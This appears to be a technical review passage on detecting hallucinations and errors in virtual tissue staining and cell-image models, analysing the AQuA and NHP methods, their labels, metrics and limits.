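Bonte and colleagues left 346,028 nuclei, or 35%, unlabelled because the markers did not reliably show where one phase ended and the next began. Some tracks were too short, some covered only one phase, and others ran past the end of the film. Many of the unlabelled nuclei were recognisable as early G1. These nuclei have only just formed, so they are small, their DNA signal is weak and neither marker is detectable. They suggest that the weak signal may have caused the tracking program to lose these nuclei. If so, the normal appearance of early G1 nuclei caused a tracking failure that removed this state from the training labels.

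The model is an autoencoder with two extra training tasks: predicting the brightness of the two markers and giving a nucleus similar embeddings in consecutive frames. Together, these tasks raised classification accuracy from 68.5% for a plain autoencoder to 82.4%, but made the reconstructions slightly worse. This accuracy applies only to labelled nuclei.

To check for a distribution shift, Bonte and colleagues ran the model on the unlabelled nuclei. They plotted a random sample in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar embeddings close together. The nuclei spread across the whole map, with many early-G1 nuclei in one corner, and the predicted phases looked plausible. They concluded that the model could still classify the unlabelled nuclei reliably.

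The predicted phases nevertheless suggest a large shift in the mix of cell states:

| | G1 | S | G2/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled nuclei, by markers | 34.2% | 40.5% | 25.3% |
| Unlabelled nuclei, by prediction | 52.9% | 23.7% | 23.4% |

The model's usual mistakes don't explain the difference. Its reported precision and recall imply that it would classify about 33% of the labelled nuclei as G1, close to the true share.

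The map is better suited to checking whether the unlabelled nuclei include any *new* kinds of nucleus, but it is weak evidence even for that. It reduces each nucleus's 256-number embedding to two dimensions, so a nucleus unlike all the others can still appear among them. Nearest-neighbour distances in the full embedding would be a better check. To measure accuracy, the team would also need correct labels for some of the excluded nuclei, which they might get by checking the films for cells that had just divided.

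The model may well classify early-G1 nuclei correctly, since they belong in the "G1" class. An anomaly detector trained only on the labelled nuclei would be less reliable on them, and could flag thousands of newly divided cells as a rare state when they are rare only in its training set.

### One real cell in eleven alarms

The false-alarm problem from the first section gets worse as the target gets rarer. Suppose 1 cell in 1,000 is in the rare state, and the detector catches 90% of such cells and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Per 1,000 cells, it raises

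$$0.9\times 1 + 0.01\times 999 \approx 0.9+10.0 = 10.9$$

alarms. About 11 cells therefore need checking, of which about 1 is real. Catching 90% may be optimistic, too. When Bailly and colleagues tested their detector on genetically altered mouse cells, it caught 68% of the cases they had defined as abnormal, although they warn that some altered cells may behave normally.

If a second detector had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 80% of the real cells and 10% of the false alarms, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. But if the false alarms are specks of debris, both detectors will probably flag the same specks, and the second will add little. The biologist needs a check that debris would fail and a rare cell would pass.

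### Evidence that could separate the causes

**Replicates and control wells** can show that a treatment raises the number of alarms even when most individual alarms are false. Suppose a drug increases the rare state from 1 to 10 cells per 1,000. With the detector above, a treated well of 1,000 cells gives about 19 alarms and a control well about 11. With one well of each, this difference is only 1.5 standard errors, counting only random variation in the number of alarms. It would be 3.3 standard errors with nine control wells, as before, and four replicates per treatment, the minimum that Serrano and colleagues recommend. Real wells also vary for other reasons, such as cell density, so the true figure would be lower. About half of the alarms in the treated wells would still be false, so the biologist would know that the drug has an effect but not which cells show it.

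Comparing wells by **position on the plate** can expose some faults that replicates miss. Cells in the outer wells often grow differently, and Serrano and colleagues advise comparing matched samples across rows and columns as well as across batches. If a treatment looks abnormal only at the edge, the position is more likely to be the cause than the drug. The cells there may still really be abnormal, since crowding changes a cell's shape. This comparison requires replicates in different positions, and controls confined to the edge would be a poor reference for the wells in the middle.

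Where an abnormality appears in the image also helps distinguish the two. Poor focus usually affects a whole field of view, while a single dying cell leaves its neighbours sharp. Serrano and colleagues describe classifiers trained to recognise bad images from focus and exposure measurements, but these need labelled examples and could misclassify an image as defective when a drug has rounded up every cell in the field.

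The evidence for these precautions is mostly practical experience. Serrano and colleagues recommend them for designing a screen but don't estimate how many rare cells each one would save or how many artefacts it would remove. Bailly and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they checked their alarms by hand, but those alarms concern mass measurements and the checks depend on the team's own reading of the films.

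A second stain is probably the strongest check on an individual cell, provided it responds to the suspected state and not to whatever made the first image look strange. A speck that is bright in the DNA channel is unlikely to also show a specific marker of cell death, although some debris glows in every channel and dead fragments may carry the marker. A missing signal is harder to interpret. In the cell-cycle study, neither marker was detectable in early-G1 nuclei, so discarding every nucleus without a marker would have removed normal cells.

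Earlier and later frames can help when a stain is ambiguous. Bonte and colleagues found that marker brightness varied so much between cells that they had to follow each nucleus over time to label its phase reliably. A film can also distinguish a small, faint nucleus from debris by showing that it came from a cell division. Most Cell Painting screens photograph fixed cells once, so this check would require a follow-up experiment on living cells.

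## AQuA: detecting false tissue in virtually stained slides

A second stain is a good way to check a doubtful cell, but laboratories adopt virtual staining partly to avoid staining the tissue at all, so they need a warning that works without the real stain. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, built AQuA (autonomous quality and hallucination assessment) to provide one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, report that it distinguished acceptable from unacceptable kidney images with 99.8% accuracy. The meaning of that figure depends on how the team decided which images were unacceptable.

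### False tissue that looks real

Pathologists make most tissue diagnoses from slides stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin colours nuclei blue or purple, and eosin colours the rest of the tissue pink. Unstained tissue glows faintly under ultraviolet light, an effect called autofluorescence. Huang and colleagues photographed this glow in thin slices of tissue, had the same slices stained with H&E, and trained a network to predict the H&E image from the autofluorescence image.

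The AQuA paper divides the network's errors into two kinds. *Unrealistic* hallucinations, such as blurred areas or wrong colours, resemble the faults of a badly prepared slide, and an expert would normally notice them. *Realistic* hallucinations look like well-stained tissue. A network might add tumour cells to benign tissue, or dividing cells that make a tumour seem more aggressive. It might also add lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), which could change the predicted response to treatment.

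Leaving cells out can be just as harmful. In one lung transplant patient, the real stain showed many immune cells, which suggested the body was rejecting the organ. An undertrained staining network produced an image that looked well stained but lacked many of the lymphocyte nuclei, and a pathologist could have read it as showing no rejection.

### Why repeated translation can expose an error

AQuA grew out of a method for restoration networks that the same group described in Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems*. The method starts like a re-degradation test, but then restores the degraded image again and repeats both steps. If $g$ is the restoration network, $f$ the forward model and $y_0$ the first restored image, each cycle computes

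$$x_n=f(y_{n-1}),\qquad y_n=g(x_n).$$

A correct output should stay the same from cycle to cycle. Suppose the true brightness of a pixel is 10 and the network returns 12, an error of 2. Each cycle multiplies this error by some factor, which determines whether it grows or shrinks.

| Factor per cycle | First output | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 3 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 | 13 | 14.5 | 16.75 |
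| 0.5 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 | 10.25 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The output changes in the first two rows, so someone who doesn't know the true value can still detect the error. In the third row, it stays at 12, just as a correct output would stay at 10.

The 2023 paper proves a general version of this. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the error in the first output, and suppose that one cycle multiplies the difference between two nearby images by at most $L$. Then

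$$\lVert y_n-y_{n-1}\rVert\;\le\;L^{\,n-1}(L+1)\,\lVert\varepsilon_0\rVert .$$

A large change therefore implies a large error. The error may still be large when the change is small, because the paper's lower bounds on the change shrink to zero as the factor approaches 1.

The proof assumes that a cycle returns every true image unchanged. A realistic hallucination could be a true image of some other sample, in which case the cycle would return it unchanged too. Re-degradation tests have the same weakness with false detail that fits the recording. Huang and colleagues warned in 2023 that their measurements might miss hallucinations in photorealistic outputs.

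Their experiments tested an easier task. For each image, they fitted an exponential curve to the changes over several cycles and gave five of the resulting numbers to a small classifier, which took about a second to train. After training on blurred photographs with one type of noise, the classifier recognised images with another type with 98.0% accuracy. A larger network that used only the restored images reached 84.5%, but the paper's table lists identical values for that network under both types of noise, which may be a copying error.

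In a second experiment, the networks sharpened low-resolution images. For a network trained on anime drawings, the method recognised microscope images as foreign with 97.1% accuracy. For a network trained on microscope images, the method's accuracy on foreign images was only 74.3%. Both experiments tested whether the method could detect unusual inputs rather than wrong outputs.

### How AQuA scores an image

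AQuA replaces the forward model with a second network, trained to turn H&E images back into autofluorescence. It then works as follows.

1. Take the measured autofluorescence image $x_0$ and the virtual H&E image under test, $y_0$.
2. Use the reverse network to predict an autofluorescence image $x_1$ from $y_0$.
3. Use a staining network to predict a new H&E image $y_1$ from $x_1$. This is always the best staining network the team has, whichever network made $y_0$.
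4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are five pairs of images. The paper calls this five cycles, counting the original pair as the first.
5. Pass all ten images through a ResNet-50 that was trained on everyday photographs, and combine its features across the cycles into one score.
6. Average the scores of several separately trained classifiers, four for kidney and five for lung, and compare the average with a threshold.

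The measured image $x_0$ gives AQuA a record of the original tissue, which the cycles alone don't provide. Suppose a piece of tissue contains ten lymphocytes but the virtual stain shows six. The reverse network generates $x_1$ from that stain, so $x_1$ may lack the faint signal that the other four left in $x_0$. Later cycles can make a flaw easier to see. For example, a nucleus with a blurred edge might lose a little more of its outline each time until it disappears.

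Correct images should change less, because the team trained the reverse network partly on how well the staining network could recover a real H&E image from the reverse network's output. In the team's tests, AQuA was significantly more accurate with the extra cycles than without them, and averaging several classifiers also helped.

The team chose thresholds of 0.5253 for kidney and 0.6263 for lung because these values caught every unacceptable image in a validation set. They applied the same thresholds to images from patients new to AQuA.

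### The results on kidney and lung

The team needed thousands of images labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. They trained one staining network per organ and saved a copy after each full pass through the training data (an *epoch*). They classed copies saved before the network's error on validation images levelled off as poor models, and later copies with lower errors as good ones. They left out copies close to the boundary between the two groups, and a pathologist checked the division. The team then gave each image the label of the model that made it.

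| | Kidney | Lung |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the test set | 3 | 1 |
| Test images | about 2,100, or 988 | 2,412 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Poor-model images caught (sensitivity) | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The paper's results section gives the size of the kidney test set as about 2,100 images, but its methods section gives that number for training and validation and 988 for testing. The smaller number is probably right, since it equals the 76 test fields multiplied by the 13 models that stained them. An accuracy of 99.8% would then mean two errors.

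Staining every field with both good and poor models was sensible because it prevented AQuA from classifying images by the tissue alone. But 988 versions of 76 fields are much weaker evidence than 988 different fields, and the lung result depends on a single patient.

The lung figures imply that AQuA wrongly rejected about 3.6% of the good-model images. If only 1 image in 100 were bad, rather than almost half as in the test, nearly four in five of its rejections would be wrong.

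Huang and colleagues also compared each virtual image with the real stain, using mean squared error, correlation and PSNR. The values for good and poor models overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. They conclude that these scores cannot detect hallucinations, which is plausible, since image-quality scores also did badly on the hallucinations planted in brain scans. Another possible explanation is that some images from poor models contain no more false tissue than images from good ones, and AQuA may have separated the two sets by detecting the style of an undertrained network.

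### The comparison with three pathologists

The team randomly selected 200 test images per organ, half from good models, and asked three pathologists to judge each image. The pathologists scored the staining of the nuclei, the cytoplasm and the space between cells from 1 to 4, and also passed or failed the image as a whole. The comparison used only images that all three gave the same verdict, which left 127 for kidney and 99 for lung.

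AQuA accepted all 66 kidney images from good models and rejected all 61 from poor ones. The pathologists agreed with it on 98.5% of the images it accepted, but they passed some of the images it rejected. In examples of these disagreements, the real stain showed nuclei in the kidney's filters and tubules that were missing from the virtual image. For lung, AQuA also accepted all 59 images from good models and rejected all 40 from poor ones.

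AQuA and the pathologists had different tasks, which weakens Huang and colleagues' claim that this performance is superhuman. The pathologists were judging stain quality, and a realistic hallucination has good stain quality by definition. AQuA also received the autofluorescence image and had trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rule used to score the comparison. The results are better evidence that pathologists cannot catch realistic hallucinations by eye than that AQuA can catch them all.

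Requiring a unanimous verdict also removed the images that experts found hardest to agree on, including just over half of the lung images.

### Does AQuA find errors, or recognise bad models?

Oh and colleagues object to labels based on a model's training status because well-trained models also hallucinate, though less than poor ones. They similarly object to the detector in *Scalable, trustworthy generative model for virtual multi-staining from H&E whole slide images* (Ounissi, Sarbout and colleagues, 2025), which flags corrupted input slides, because a robust model might stain those slides correctly.

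A detector could score perfectly on the team's labels and still miss false tissue. Suppose a good model makes 100 images, 5 of which contain false tissue, and a poor model makes 100 images that all contain false tissue. A detector that recognises only which model made an image would accept all the good model's images and reject all the poor model's. Its accuracy by the team's labels would be 100%, but a hospital using the good model would get no warning about any of the 5 images with false tissue.

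The design makes this kind of recognition fairly easy, because the good and poor models in the test were copies of the network that supplied the training images, saved at other epochs. A copy saved after 300 epochs may produce tissue in much the same style as one saved after 310, so the test models were not very different from those used to train AQuA.

AQuA accepted one lung image that all three pathologists failed. This counted as a correct answer because the image was labeled as the output of a good model. The image consisted almost entirely of red blood cells, and Huang and colleagues explain that AQuA's training images contained few of them. They add that pathologists usually ignore such areas, so the case is not a proven hallucination, but it does show that AQuA can accept an image that experts reject when the tissue is unfamiliar.

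The paper provides some evidence that AQuA can detect failures other than those of undertrained models. The team trained another staining network on only 66 pairs of kidney images, so that it *overfitted*, meaning that it learned those images well but failed on new ones. This network left out many nuclei and blurred others, a different pattern from the undertrained models. AQuA's training had included no overfitted models, yet it separated all of this network's images from the good ones. However, the errors were severe and widespread, so the test is only weak evidence that AQuA would detect one missing cell in an otherwise correct image.

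Maps of the image regions that most influenced AQuA's score are more direct evidence. *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first version of the work, and the team added the maps later. In the examples shown, the maps highlighted missing tissue and areas of high background, and many of the larger highlighted regions also differed from the real stain. AQuA therefore seems to respond to some real errors, but a few examples cannot show how many it misses.

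The team also compared its best staining network's output with real stains in 76 kidney fields and found no significant difference in the number or average size of nuclei. A network could pass this check and still make isolated mistakes, because an invented nucleus in one place can offset a missing one elsewhere.

A better test would use images from a single good model. The team already has the matching H&E images, so it could measure each virtual image's error against its real stain and check whether AQuA gives the worst images the worst scores. Pixel-based metrics would measure this error poorly, and a pathologist might have to compare the pairs and mark the false tissue.

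This test should include the best staining network, which a hospital would presumably use on patients. In the published tests, that network was used in the cycles but not to make the images being tested. If it were used for both, the reverse network might turn a false nucleus back into the autofluorescence that led to it, just as a reverse network would hide the false DNA signal of the swollen nuclei described earlier. The images would then stay the same from cycle to cycle.

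The labels do suit a different use of AQuA, deciding whether to adopt a staining model at all, because a label based on training directly identifies which models are poor. A version called M-AQuA averages the scores of several images from one model and accepts or rejects the model as a whole. Even two images per model were enough to separate five poor lung models from five good ones. M-AQuA also correctly classified 60 other models, including 20 overfitted ones.

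### The reverse network and the computing time

Oh and colleagues also object that AQuA needs a reverse network and that repeated translation takes time. A laboratory that already has matched pairs of images can easily train the reverse network on the same pairs with input and target swapped. Getting a reverse network is harder when the staining network was trained without matched pairs, although some of these networks, such as CycleGAN, learn the reverse translation anyway.

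Oh and colleagues tested two simpler detectors that translate an image back once and measure the mismatch. Both ranked errors hardly better than chance. Oh and colleagues did not run AQuA, which adds more cycles and a classifier trained on examples of failure, so we can't infer AQuA's performance from their result.

Huang and colleagues report that AQuA takes one to two seconds per field. They compare this with 30 to 60 minutes for staining a slide by machine and up to an hour for a thorough check by eye. But a slide can contain thousands of fields, and one with 3,000 would take 50 to 100 minutes unless the laboratory processed several fields at once.

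The networks may not be the main cause of the delay. The paper reports an average of 2.6 milliseconds to translate one field once, so the eight extra translations would take about 21 milliseconds per field, or roughly a minute for the whole slide.

### Which shifts the tests covered

To test AQuA on an unfamiliar organ, the team ran the kidney version on lung images and the lung version on kidney images. The two organs had also been imaged on different microscopes. AQuA still caught 98.9% of the poor-model images. This figure doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that rejected every image from an unfamiliar organ would score 100%. Further training on the new organ improved the results.

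AQuA can also check real H&E slides, starting from the stained image and predicting the autofluorescence. After training on similar slides, it made no errors on 220 lung fields, half from slides that pathologists had rated good and half from slides they had rated bad. A harder test used lung slides prepared at 49 sites and held in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. After further training on images from ten good slides, AQuA was 87.6% accurate on 989 images. The team did not adapt the staining and reverse networks to these slides, so AQuA can apparently work even when the cycles are imperfect.

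Pathologists assigned these labels, so Oh and colleagues' objection to labels based on a model's training history does not apply. But the faults were visible to pathologists, such as poor focus, air bubbles and missing haematoxylin. They resemble unrealistic hallucinations, and chemical staining cannot produce realistic cells that were not in the tissue.

None of the tests gave a well-trained staining network an input unlike its training data. AQuA was tested on an organ it had not been trained on, but the staining networks had been trained on that organ. Huang and colleagues list changes in sample preparation, microscope hardware, tissue storage and biology as reasons to keep checking an approved model, but they did not test whether AQuA detects the errors such changes cause.

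The virtually stained tissue also came from patients with non-cancerous kidney disease and from lung transplant recipients. AQuA has therefore not yet been tested on invented tumour cells or false dividing cells in tumours, two of the dangers the paper describes.

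## Predicting a staining model's errors from its internal features

*Detecting Hallucinations in Virtual Histology with Neural Precursors* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) introduced the Neural Hallucination Precursor (NHP), which uses only numbers that the staining network already computes while producing its output. The method assumes that an image the network will stain badly has a different embedding from the images it stains well. AQuA, the detector of Huang and colleagues, instead works on a finished virtual stain and needs a second network to translate it back. A 2026 revision of the NHP paper added a small check by a pathologist.

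### A bank of good examples

NHP needs a calibration set of input images with matching real stains, which can come from the staining network's training data.

1. Stain every calibration image virtually and measure how similar the result is to the real stain. Oh and colleagues use three measures: PSNR, MS-SSIM (structural similarity at several scales) and LPIPS, which compares the images' features in a pretrained network.
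2. Remove the worst results. An image stays only if it passes a cut-off on all three measures.
3. For each remaining image, take one layer of the staining network and average each of its channels over the whole image. Store the resulting lists of numbers as a bank.
4. For a new image, compute the same list, $z$, and find $r_k$, the nearest-neighbour distance from the first section, using the bank as the training embeddings.
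5. Multiply this distance by a power of the original length of $z$, the *feature norm*.

The confidence score is

$$f=-r_k\times\lVert z\rVert^{\gamma}.$$

The minus sign gives images far from the bank a low score, and the laboratory rejects every image below a chosen threshold.

Four settings have to be tuned for each staining network.

| Setting | What it controls | Values tried | What the search chose |
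|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | which layer supplies the embedding | five depths, from the first layer to the next-to-last | usually the deepest, sometimes an early one, never the middle |
| Share removed, $q$ | how strict the cut-off for the bank is | 0, 25, 50 or 75% | always 75% |
| Neighbour, $k$ | which bank entry to measure the distance to | six values from 1 to 200 | varied |
| Exponent, $\gamma$ | how the feature norm changes the score | −10 to 10 in steps of 0.5 | varied |

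A small $k$ makes the score depend on a few bank entries, one of which may be atypical. A large $k$ can make rare tissue look suspicious even when the network stains it well. For example, if only 20 bank entries show a rare kind of gland, the 50th nearest entry to a new image of that gland must show something else.

The exponent $\gamma$ can reverse the ranking of two images. Suppose the nearest bank entry is (3, 4) and two new images have embeddings (4, 3) and (2, 1.5). These embeddings point in the same direction, so both lie 0.28 from the entry after scaling to unit length, but their norms are 5 and 2.5. With $\gamma=0$, both images score −0.28. With $\gamma=-1$, they score −0.06 and −0.11, so the second looks less reliable. With $\gamma=1$, they score −1.41 and −0.71, so the first looks less reliable. In image classifiers, familiar images tend to have larger norms, but Oh and colleagues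 saw no reason to expect this in virtual staining, so they used the calibration data to choose $\gamma$.

They tune the settings by holding back a quarter of the calibration set, including its bad results, and keeping the combination that best predicts which of these images the network stained badly. Searching the grid of 4,920 combinations took 97 seconds on a desktop processor. Scoring 100 image patches then takes less than a millisecond, compared with about three seconds to stain them.

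Tuning on real errors addresses a problem that Li, Lu and colleagues describe in feature-based OOD detectors. Only a few dimensions of an embedding help separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, and a developer without examples of the unfamiliar images can't tell which dimensions those are or which distance measure suits them. NHP is tuned on examples of what it should detect, but only on the errors that occur in the calibration set.

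### Measuring what the monitor leaves behind

Oh and colleagues evaluate a monitor by abstention. They reject the share $p$ of outputs with the lowest confidence, average the similarity scores of the rest, and repeat this for every $p$ from 0 to almost 1. The area under the resulting curve, $A$, is high if the monitor rejects bad outputs first. They then scale it:

$$\text{HRP}=\frac{A_{\text{monitor}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}.$$

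HRP stands for hallucination rejection preference. A random monitor leaves the average similarity score unchanged at any rejection rate. A perfect monitor rejects outputs in order of their true similarity scores, lowest first. If the areas are 0.70 for random rejection, 0.82 for the monitor and 0.90 for perfect rejection, the HRP is (0.82 − 0.70)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.6. A negative value means the monitor tends to reject the better outputs.

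The scaling prevents a monitor from scoring well just because its staining model is good. If a better model raised the random area to 0.80 and the other two areas stayed the same, the HRP would fall to 0.2. But the HRP weights all rejection rates equally, so half of its weight falls on rates above 50%. A hospital that can reject only 5% of its images would need the result at that rate, which could be better or worse than the overall HRP.

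No monitor can reach an HRP of 1 on all three similarity measures at once, because the measures rank the images differently. Kendall's tau between any two measures was about 0.4 to 0.5, so they put roughly 70 to 75% of image pairs in the same order. The HRPs below are percentages averaged over the three measures.

### Hallucinations on familiar images

Oh and colleagues sorted the causes of hallucination by the stage at which they arise. They tested each cause by changing one part of a system that turns stimulated Raman scattering (SRS) images of unstained prostate cancer tissue into H&E images. SRS microscopy measures how strongly chemical bonds in the tissue respond at chosen frequencies. This system uses four frequencies, and each provides one input channel, or *band*, for the network.

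| Stage | Cause | Experimental change |
|---|---|---|
| Data | noise, or too little information to determine the stain | add noise; use two bands instead of four |
| Training | incomplete training, or many networks that fit the data equally well | stop training early; replace a network trained on matched pairs with one trained without them |
| Use | unfamiliar images, or deliberate tampering | corrupt the test images; add small changes designed to cause errors |

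Every change lowered the average MS-SSIM. The causes in the first two rows matter most for the argument about OOD detection because they produce errors on familiar images. Oh and colleagues found hallucinations even on the training images, so the network can stain an image wrongly even when it isn't OOD.

An OOD image does not always lead to a hallucination. Corrupting the test images lowered the average MS-SSIM only from 0.464 to 0.435. Scores for the original and corrupted images overlapped heavily, and the size of the effect varied from image to image.

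Suppose a hospital virtually stains 1,000 image patches, 100 of them from a new scanner. False tissue appears in 20 of the 100 new patches and in 45 of the 900 familiar ones. An OOD detector that flagged every patch from the new scanner and no others would flag 80 patches without false tissue and miss 45 of the 65 patches with it.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) made the same argument about classifiers, and this is why Jaeger and colleagues asked researchers to test detectors on actual failures. A classifier always fails on an object that its labels don't cover, but a staining network has no labels to choose from and can in principle draw a cell type it has never seen. Oh and colleagues cite the drug-screen study by Tonks and colleagues as proof of this, but that study's results on new cell types were mixed.

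The small drop in MS-SSIM is also weak evidence that OOD images are usually harmless, because the corruptions, such as blur, noise and slightly misaligned bands, were designed to preserve the tissue content. A disease absent from the training set might reduce staining quality far more. The argument still holds, since it requires only that the network stains some OOD images well and some familiar images badly.

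### Results across tissues and networks

The main experiments covered seven staining tasks from three datasets. The first dataset is the prostate images. The second pairs a DNA dye with the immune cell markers CD3 and CD8 in kidney cancer. The third, MIST, pairs H&E with four antibody stains used in breast cancer: ER, HER2, PR and Ki67. For each task, Oh and colleagues trained ten copies of each of two staining networks, 140 in all, and tuned NHP ten times for every copy.

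All the networks were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train against a *discriminator*, a second network trained to distinguish virtual stains from real ones. The table compares NHP with ALOCC, a method that uses the discriminator's rating of the virtual stain as the confidence score. The numbers in each pair are for the two networks in the order listed.

| Task | Staining networks | HRP of ALOCC (%) | HRP of NHP (%) |
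|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, SRS → H&E | Pix2PixHD, VSGD+pNCE | −33, 0 | 49, 37 |
| Kidney, DNA dye → CD3 | Pix2PixHD, VSGD+pNCE | −31, 16 | 51, 49 |
| Kidney, DNA dye → CD8 | Pix2PixHD, VSGD+pNCE | −7, 16 | 46, 34 |
| Breast, H&E → ER | CycleGAN, CUT | 3, 1 | 69, 62 |
| Breast, H&E → HER2 | CycleGAN, CUT | 12, 3 | 51, 43 |
| Breast, H&E → PR | CycleGAN, CUT | 9, −26 | 69, 58 |
| Breast, H&E → Ki67 | CycleGAN, CUT | 25, 4 | 67, 48 |

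NHP averaged 52.4% and ALOCC −0.7%. The two back-translation detectors from the previous section, which the team ran only with CycleGAN, also averaged close to zero. A discriminator is poorly suited to detecting hallucinations because the staining network is trained throughout to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, and a realistic hallucination should by definition be classified that way too. ALOCC's results also had a standard deviation of up to 46 points between copies of the same network.

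NHP's lead is partly due to an unequal comparison, because NHP tuned its settings on calibration images with known errors and its three rivals did not. On the prostate images stained by Pix2PixHD, ALOCC scored well below zero on average, so tuning it on the calibration set might have reversed its ranking of the images and made it better than chance.

The method of Ounissi and colleagues also differs somewhat from ALOCC. It applies a discriminator to the incoming H&E image, calculates how much the discriminator's rating varies across the image, and flags values outside a normal range, for example 3.11 to 14.86%. It can exclude background and badly degraded slides, which is a different task from ranking the errors in virtual stains.

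Variants of NHP that the team tuned in the same way give fairer comparisons. Replacing the nearest-neighbour distance with a mixture of Gaussian distributions lowered the average HRP only to 48.9%, and ignoring the feature norm lowered it to 47.8%. Leaving the bad results in the bank lowered it more, to 40.1%. Removing 75%, the highest share tried, always worked best in the search, so a stricter cut-off might work even better.

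The 40.1% also shows that distance from ordinary images predicted quite a lot about staining quality in these data, although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error. With nothing removed, the bank represents the calibration images in general, so NHP measures roughly what a standard OOD detector does, except that its other settings are still tuned on errors.

NHP's average HRP was 49.6% on corrupted images and 44.9% on adversarial images, in which an algorithm had changed each pixel slightly, over 10 to 50 steps, to make the virtual stain as wrong as possible. Its average was lower than on the calibration images used for tuning by 1.4 points on ordinary test images, 4.0 on corrupted images and about 8.7 on adversarial ones.

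These attacks targeted only the staining network, not the monitor. An attacker who knew about NHP could also try to keep the embedding close to the bank, which would be a much harder test. The corruption tests contained only technical shifts, so they don't show how NHP would perform on an unfamiliar disease or organ.

### Good staining models can be hard to monitor

A staining model that makes more errors can be safer if a monitor catches more of them. Suppose model A produces 5 bad images in 100 and the monitor catches 2, while model B produces 10 and the monitor catches 8. Pathologists would see 3 bad images from A and 2 from B.

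Oh and colleagues found that better models were often harder to monitor. For each task, they ranked the 20 models by average image quality and by NHP's HRP. With PSNR as the quality measure, the rank correlation was −0.54 for the CD3 stain and −0.63 for the ER stain, and for both stains, none of the top five models on one ranking were in the top five on the other. They speculate that better networks map all images into a smaller region of the embedding space, leaving less distance between good and bad images.

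Differences between the two network designs could produce a similar correlation. Each task has 20 models, ten copies of each design. Suppose every copy of one design has better image quality but a lower HRP than every copy of the other, while within each design the two rankings are unrelated. Of the 190 pairs of models, the 100 that mix designs would all be in opposite order on the two measures, and the other 90 would split evenly between the same order and the opposite order. The correlation would be (45 − 145)/190 = −0.53, even though better image quality within a design had no effect on how easy a model was to monitor.

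This may partly explain the ER result. In *PGVMS* (2026), a paper on virtual antibody stains, CUT had a higher PSNR than CycleGAN on MIST (14.2 against 13.3 dB). NHP's HRP for ER was lower with CUT. The explanation fits the CD3 result less well, because NHP's average HRP was almost the same for both designs. Calculating the correlation separately for each design would settle this. Either way, average image quality alone is a poor guide to how well a monitor will work.

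### When a low score isn't a hallucination

NHP uses the similarity scores to choose which images enter the bank, select its settings, and measure success in the final test. If the scores penalise something other than false tissue, NHP learns to predict that instead.

The breast cancer images are the most doubtful in this respect. Antibody stains and H&E are usually applied to neighbouring tissue slices, so the real stain used as ground truth shows slightly different cells in slightly different places. *From Pixels to Pathology* (2025) reports that even small shifts can drastically lower SSIM and PSNR while leaving diagnostic features intact.

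Misalignment can also make a blurred image score better than a sharp one. Suppose a row of pixels in the real stain alternates between 0 and 100, and a network draws the same pattern shifted by one pixel. Every pixel is off by 100, so the mean squared error is 10,000. A uniform grey of 50 is off by 50 everywhere, so its mean squared error is only 2,500. *PGVMS* reports a similar effect on real images, where Gaussian blur raised SSIM from 0.200 to 0.256 for CycleGAN and from 0.205 to 0.263 for CUT, the two networks that Oh and colleagues used on MIST. *SCFANet* (2025) also warns about blur and treats PSNR and SSIM only as reference points.

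A similarity score can also miss large errors in the stain's meaning. *USIGAN* (2025) compares two methods for the PR stain with similar SSIM scores. The correlation between the strength of the virtual stain and that of the real stain was 66% for one method and 7% for the other.

NHP's highest HRPs came from these breast images, but they may not show that it detects false tissue especially well there. When the slices don't line up, a finely textured patch loses more similarity than a smooth one, whatever the network generates. Texture is probably easy to detect from an embedding, so a monitor could have a high HRP just by detecting textured patches. The prostate and kidney results are lower, between 34 and 51%, but more trustworthy because their input and target images are properly paired.

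The pathologist's check used the prostate images. The team tuned NHP on a different similarity measure, which compares the structure of two images using a pretrained network, and sampled patches from the top and bottom 10% of NHP's scores. Without knowing the scores, the pathologist compared high- and low-scoring patches alongside their real stains and judged which looked more hallucinated. Each trial counted +1 if the pathologist's choice matched NHP's ranking, −1 if it didn't and 0 for a tie.

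The average over 22 trials was 0.41, so agreements outnumbered disagreements by nine. There were at most 15 agreements, which would leave 6 disagreements and one tie. The result is modest for the easiest version of the task, in which the patches came from opposite ends of NHP's ranking, and it comes from one pathologist's judgments. Oh and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the similarity measure and call for measures designed for tissue images.

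One option is to base the error on what the stain is used to measure. *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026) uses a fixed segmentation network to measure collagen in both the real and the virtual slide and takes the difference as the error. Because NHP can be tuned on any error measure, a laboratory that uses the stain to measure collagen could tune NHP on this difference. A shift of a few pixels would then no longer count as a serious error, but the total could still be right when the collagen is in the wrong place.

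### Using NHP in a laboratory

A laboratory needs calibration images with real stains and access to the staining network's internal layers, which commercial software may not provide. The main experiments used about 3,000 to 7,000 patches per task. In a test on selected tasks, most monitors worked about as well with 100 to 200 patches. On the prostate images, however, performance declined with smaller sets, although NHP remained competitive down to about 1,000 patches.

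Errors in the real stains can distort the tuning. If a real slide has a fold or a smear that the input image lacks, a correct virtual stain gets a low similarity score. NHP may then learn to reject similar tissue, so someone has to check the calibration slides before tuning.

The single score also doesn't show where in the patch an error is. Averaging each channel over the patch can shrink the effect of a small error to almost nothing. Suppose a layer has 64 × 64 positions and a false dividing cell raises one channel by 10 at four of them. The channel's average rises by 40/4,096, or about 0.01. Oh and colleagues suggest skipping the average and producing a map of scores, which would suit the search for tiny metastases or dividing cells, but they haven't tested this approach.

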